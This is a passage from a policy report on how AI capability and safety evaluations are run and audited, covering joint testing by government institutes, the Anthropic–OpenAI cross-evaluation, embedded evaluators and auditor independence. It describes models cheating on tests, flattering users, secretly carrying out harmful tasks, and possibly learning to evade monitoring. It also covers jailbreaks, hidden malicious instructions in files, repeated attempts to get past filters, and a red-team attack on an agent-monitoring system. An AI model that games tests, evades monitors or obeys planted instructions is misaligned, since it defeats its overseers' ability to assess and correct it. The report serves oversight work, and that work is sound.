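METR considers none of these numbers robust. It instead used other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

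How testers should score cheating depends on the danger they are testing for. A model that steals the answer to a research problem has not shown that it can do research, but in a hacking test, breaking into the file with the answers may be the ability that worries people. A shared procedure would therefore need a rule for each test. It would also need someone to read the transcripts, because a tester who doesn't notice the cheating will count it as success.

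### When governments run the same test

Government institutes have had similar trouble with much simpler tests. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested the model Llama 3.1 405B on school maths problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports initial scores of 96.4% for the American institute, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for the Singaporean. The teams shared their code and output logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and how much they allowed the model to write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

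A reading test gave scores of 82.7, 77.5 and 73.3, and the differences did not come from an error. The Americans got the highest score by letting the model reason step by step and spending more time on its instructions. A developer that wanted its model to stay below a danger threshold could make less effort. The procedure therefore has to set a minimum effort or let an outsider try to improve on the developer's result.

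A larger exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. For the hacking tests, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU agreed on the same starting settings and then varied them one at a time. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the limit on how much text the agents could process produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warns that this may not hold for more capable models, and a higher limit did help in the simulated network attack. It suggests finding the point where a comparable model stops improving and setting the limit above it. The two models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what they can do.

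Other institutes tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they defined a pass. An agent asked to find a fake passport had to refuse. But an agent given a harmless task involving a file with a hidden malicious instruction failed if it refused the whole task. A scoring rule that rewarded every refusal would have given the highest score to an agent that refused every task.

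The institutes also tried using AI models as judges. One judge disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages the judges were more lenient than people. If the first judge were too lenient in every disagreement, an agent that deserved to pass 40% of its tasks would appear to pass 63%. Developers can use such judges to find cases for people to review, but people need to check the judges' results before a threshold decision is based on them.

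A measurement procedure must specify the tasks, the budget, the harness, the model's memory, the reasoning effort, the treatment of cheating and how software reads the answers. As with the banks' risk models, no list will catch every setting that matters. The 2024 teams found their errors only because they could read one another's code and logs. A common core should give reviewers the same access and require developers to record their settings before they see any results.

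### When developers test each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each switched off some of the safeguards around its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They tested for bad tendencies, such as helping with crimes or flattering users, but did not test whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

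*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users plan attacks or make drugs. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when users tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training, and they refused to answer up to 70% of questions meant to provoke false statements.

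Anthropic and OpenAI each published some results that favoured the other, which makes the exercise more credible. But both warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. In a test of whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful task, Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of this gap to Anthropic's software, which did not keep a model's hidden reasoning between steps. A year later, keeping that reasoning helped to triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

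Exchanges in which developers test each other's models are more useful for finding blind spots than for deciding whether two companies meet the same standard. OpenAI said standardised test software would make future rounds easier. Anthropic expected exchanges to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising, and thought publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers.

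### Judging two different safeguards

Even with perfect measurement, reviewers would still have to decide whether different safeguards are equally good. Suppose the common core says that no more than 10% of skilled attackers, each given a week, may get useful help with a biological weapon. Developer A opens its model to everyone and filters its answers strictly. Developer B admits only vetted laboratories and filters lightly, because they need some of the material. A reviewer hires people to play the attackers, with these invented results:

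| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who get past the identity check | No check | 20 of 100 |
| Testers given access who get useful help | 4 of 100 | 10 of 50 |
| Estimated share of attackers who succeed | 4% | 20% × 20% = 4% |
| Cautious estimate | About 9% | About 28% × 32% = 9% |

The cautious estimate uses the highest success rates reasonably compatible with the results. It is below 10% for both developers, so the reviewer could declare their safeguards equivalent for this purpose, even though the safeguards have almost nothing in common.

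The multiplication for Developer B assumes that impostors who fool the identity check are no better than other testers at getting round the filters, but they are probably more skilled. If they beat the filters 60% of the time, 12% of attackers would succeed and Developer B would fail. The reviewer should have the same people attack both barriers in turn, which would take more testers.

The required outcome also has to be defined by how many attackers succeed, rather than how many requests get through. If a filter stops 99.6% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 500 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one through.

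Deciding whether different practices are equivalent would resemble reviewing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and lets companies argue how they meet them. That approach suits a core standard that leaves methods open.

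Feakins and colleagues think AI developers use safety cases too narrowly, by testing a finished model and arguing that nothing bad happened. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests before release are only part of the evidence. A reviewer of Developer A's filters should therefore also ask how the company trained the model and how it will notice a new way round the filters. The reviewer's decision should lapse when someone finds a new way round the filters or the developer releases a more capable model.

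### Outsiders inside the company

An outsider with access only to the finished model cannot tell whether a developer ran all 200 test attempts it promised or stopped at 150. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators have started. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It is less clear whether OpenAI's have begun. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. That was a single exercise,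 though, rather than a continuing presence.

What evaluators may publish matters as much as what they see, and the terms have varied a great deal during 2026.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders could see | What the company could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with several developers, February to March | Non-public information from each company | No veto over the report, but a company could redact information or leave without anyone being told |
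| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and some internal incidents | OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on non-public information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, October | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Publication needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |

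METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Companies' right to leave the pilot quietly is a particular problem, because those with the most to hide have the most reason to use it. METR says that OpenAI's review in June did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on such a test as formal oversight.

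The October terms are clearly better. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. METR had already shown it would criticise the company in May, when METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report drew too much from a staff survey with a small sample.

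Six people can read only a fraction of what a large developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, calls the arrangement a pilot and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A small team could still do a lot to check a common core by testing a few promises thoroughly, if the evaluators choose which ones and the company doesn't know their choices in advance.

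### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

The White House Accord commits six companies to outside audits, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do them, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on qualifications, but people without that interest share the concern. NDTV reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

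The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but a harsh report could lose it business with Anthropic worth far more than the evaluation fee.

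METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free computing and access to their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because a developer can withdraw that access. An evaluator that depends on donations may also struggle to grow as fast as the companies it examines.

Governments could choose the evaluators. In February 2025 the American AI Safety Institute picked Scale AI as an evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* said developers would be able to test a model once and share the results with institutes in several countries. This form of mutual recognition would save small developers from repeating tests. But Scale AI also sold training data to AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company. An accreditor would have to keep checking an evaluator's ownership and customers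 after approving it.

It seems best for developers not to approve, choose or directly pay their own auditors. A public body, or a standards body that the developers don't control, could decide who qualifies as an auditor, assign one to each developer, and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. No developer could then reward a lenient auditor with more work. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI should approve auditors only if its founders do not control it.

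### Does a pass create false confidence?

In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) warns that a model may be unsafe even if it passes a test in which experts try to misuse it. The experts may be less inventive than real attackers, and nobody can try every possible request. Several models that are each below a threshold might also be dangerous in combination.

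A pass can still be useful evidence. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and a test detects it in 16 of those 20 without raising false alarms. The 80 harmless models and 4 dangerous ones pass, so about 5% of the models that pass are dangerous, compared with 20% of all the models tested.

A pass is much less informative if developers can keep trying. If a developer runs the test five times with slightly different settings and reports only the best result, a dangerous model has a 67% chance of passing at least once, assuming the runs are independent. About 14% of the models with a pass would then be dangerous. The certificate would look the same whether the result came from a single run or was the best of five, which is a strong reason to make developers register each test in advance and report every result.

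People may also forget what a pass covered. Many of the journalists who compared Astra's two incompatible scores left out ARC Prize's explanation, even though it was available. A certificate for a common core should therefore itself state which dangers the auditor examined and under which release condition, what the company withheld, and when the result expires.

More capable models could make good results harder to trust. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI's monitoring caught the misbehaviour and OpenAI reported it. METR might be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need to see how the company trained the model and check whether the company's monitoring catches misbehaviour planted by the evaluators, because testing the finished model more often would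 not show whether it had learned to avoid detection.
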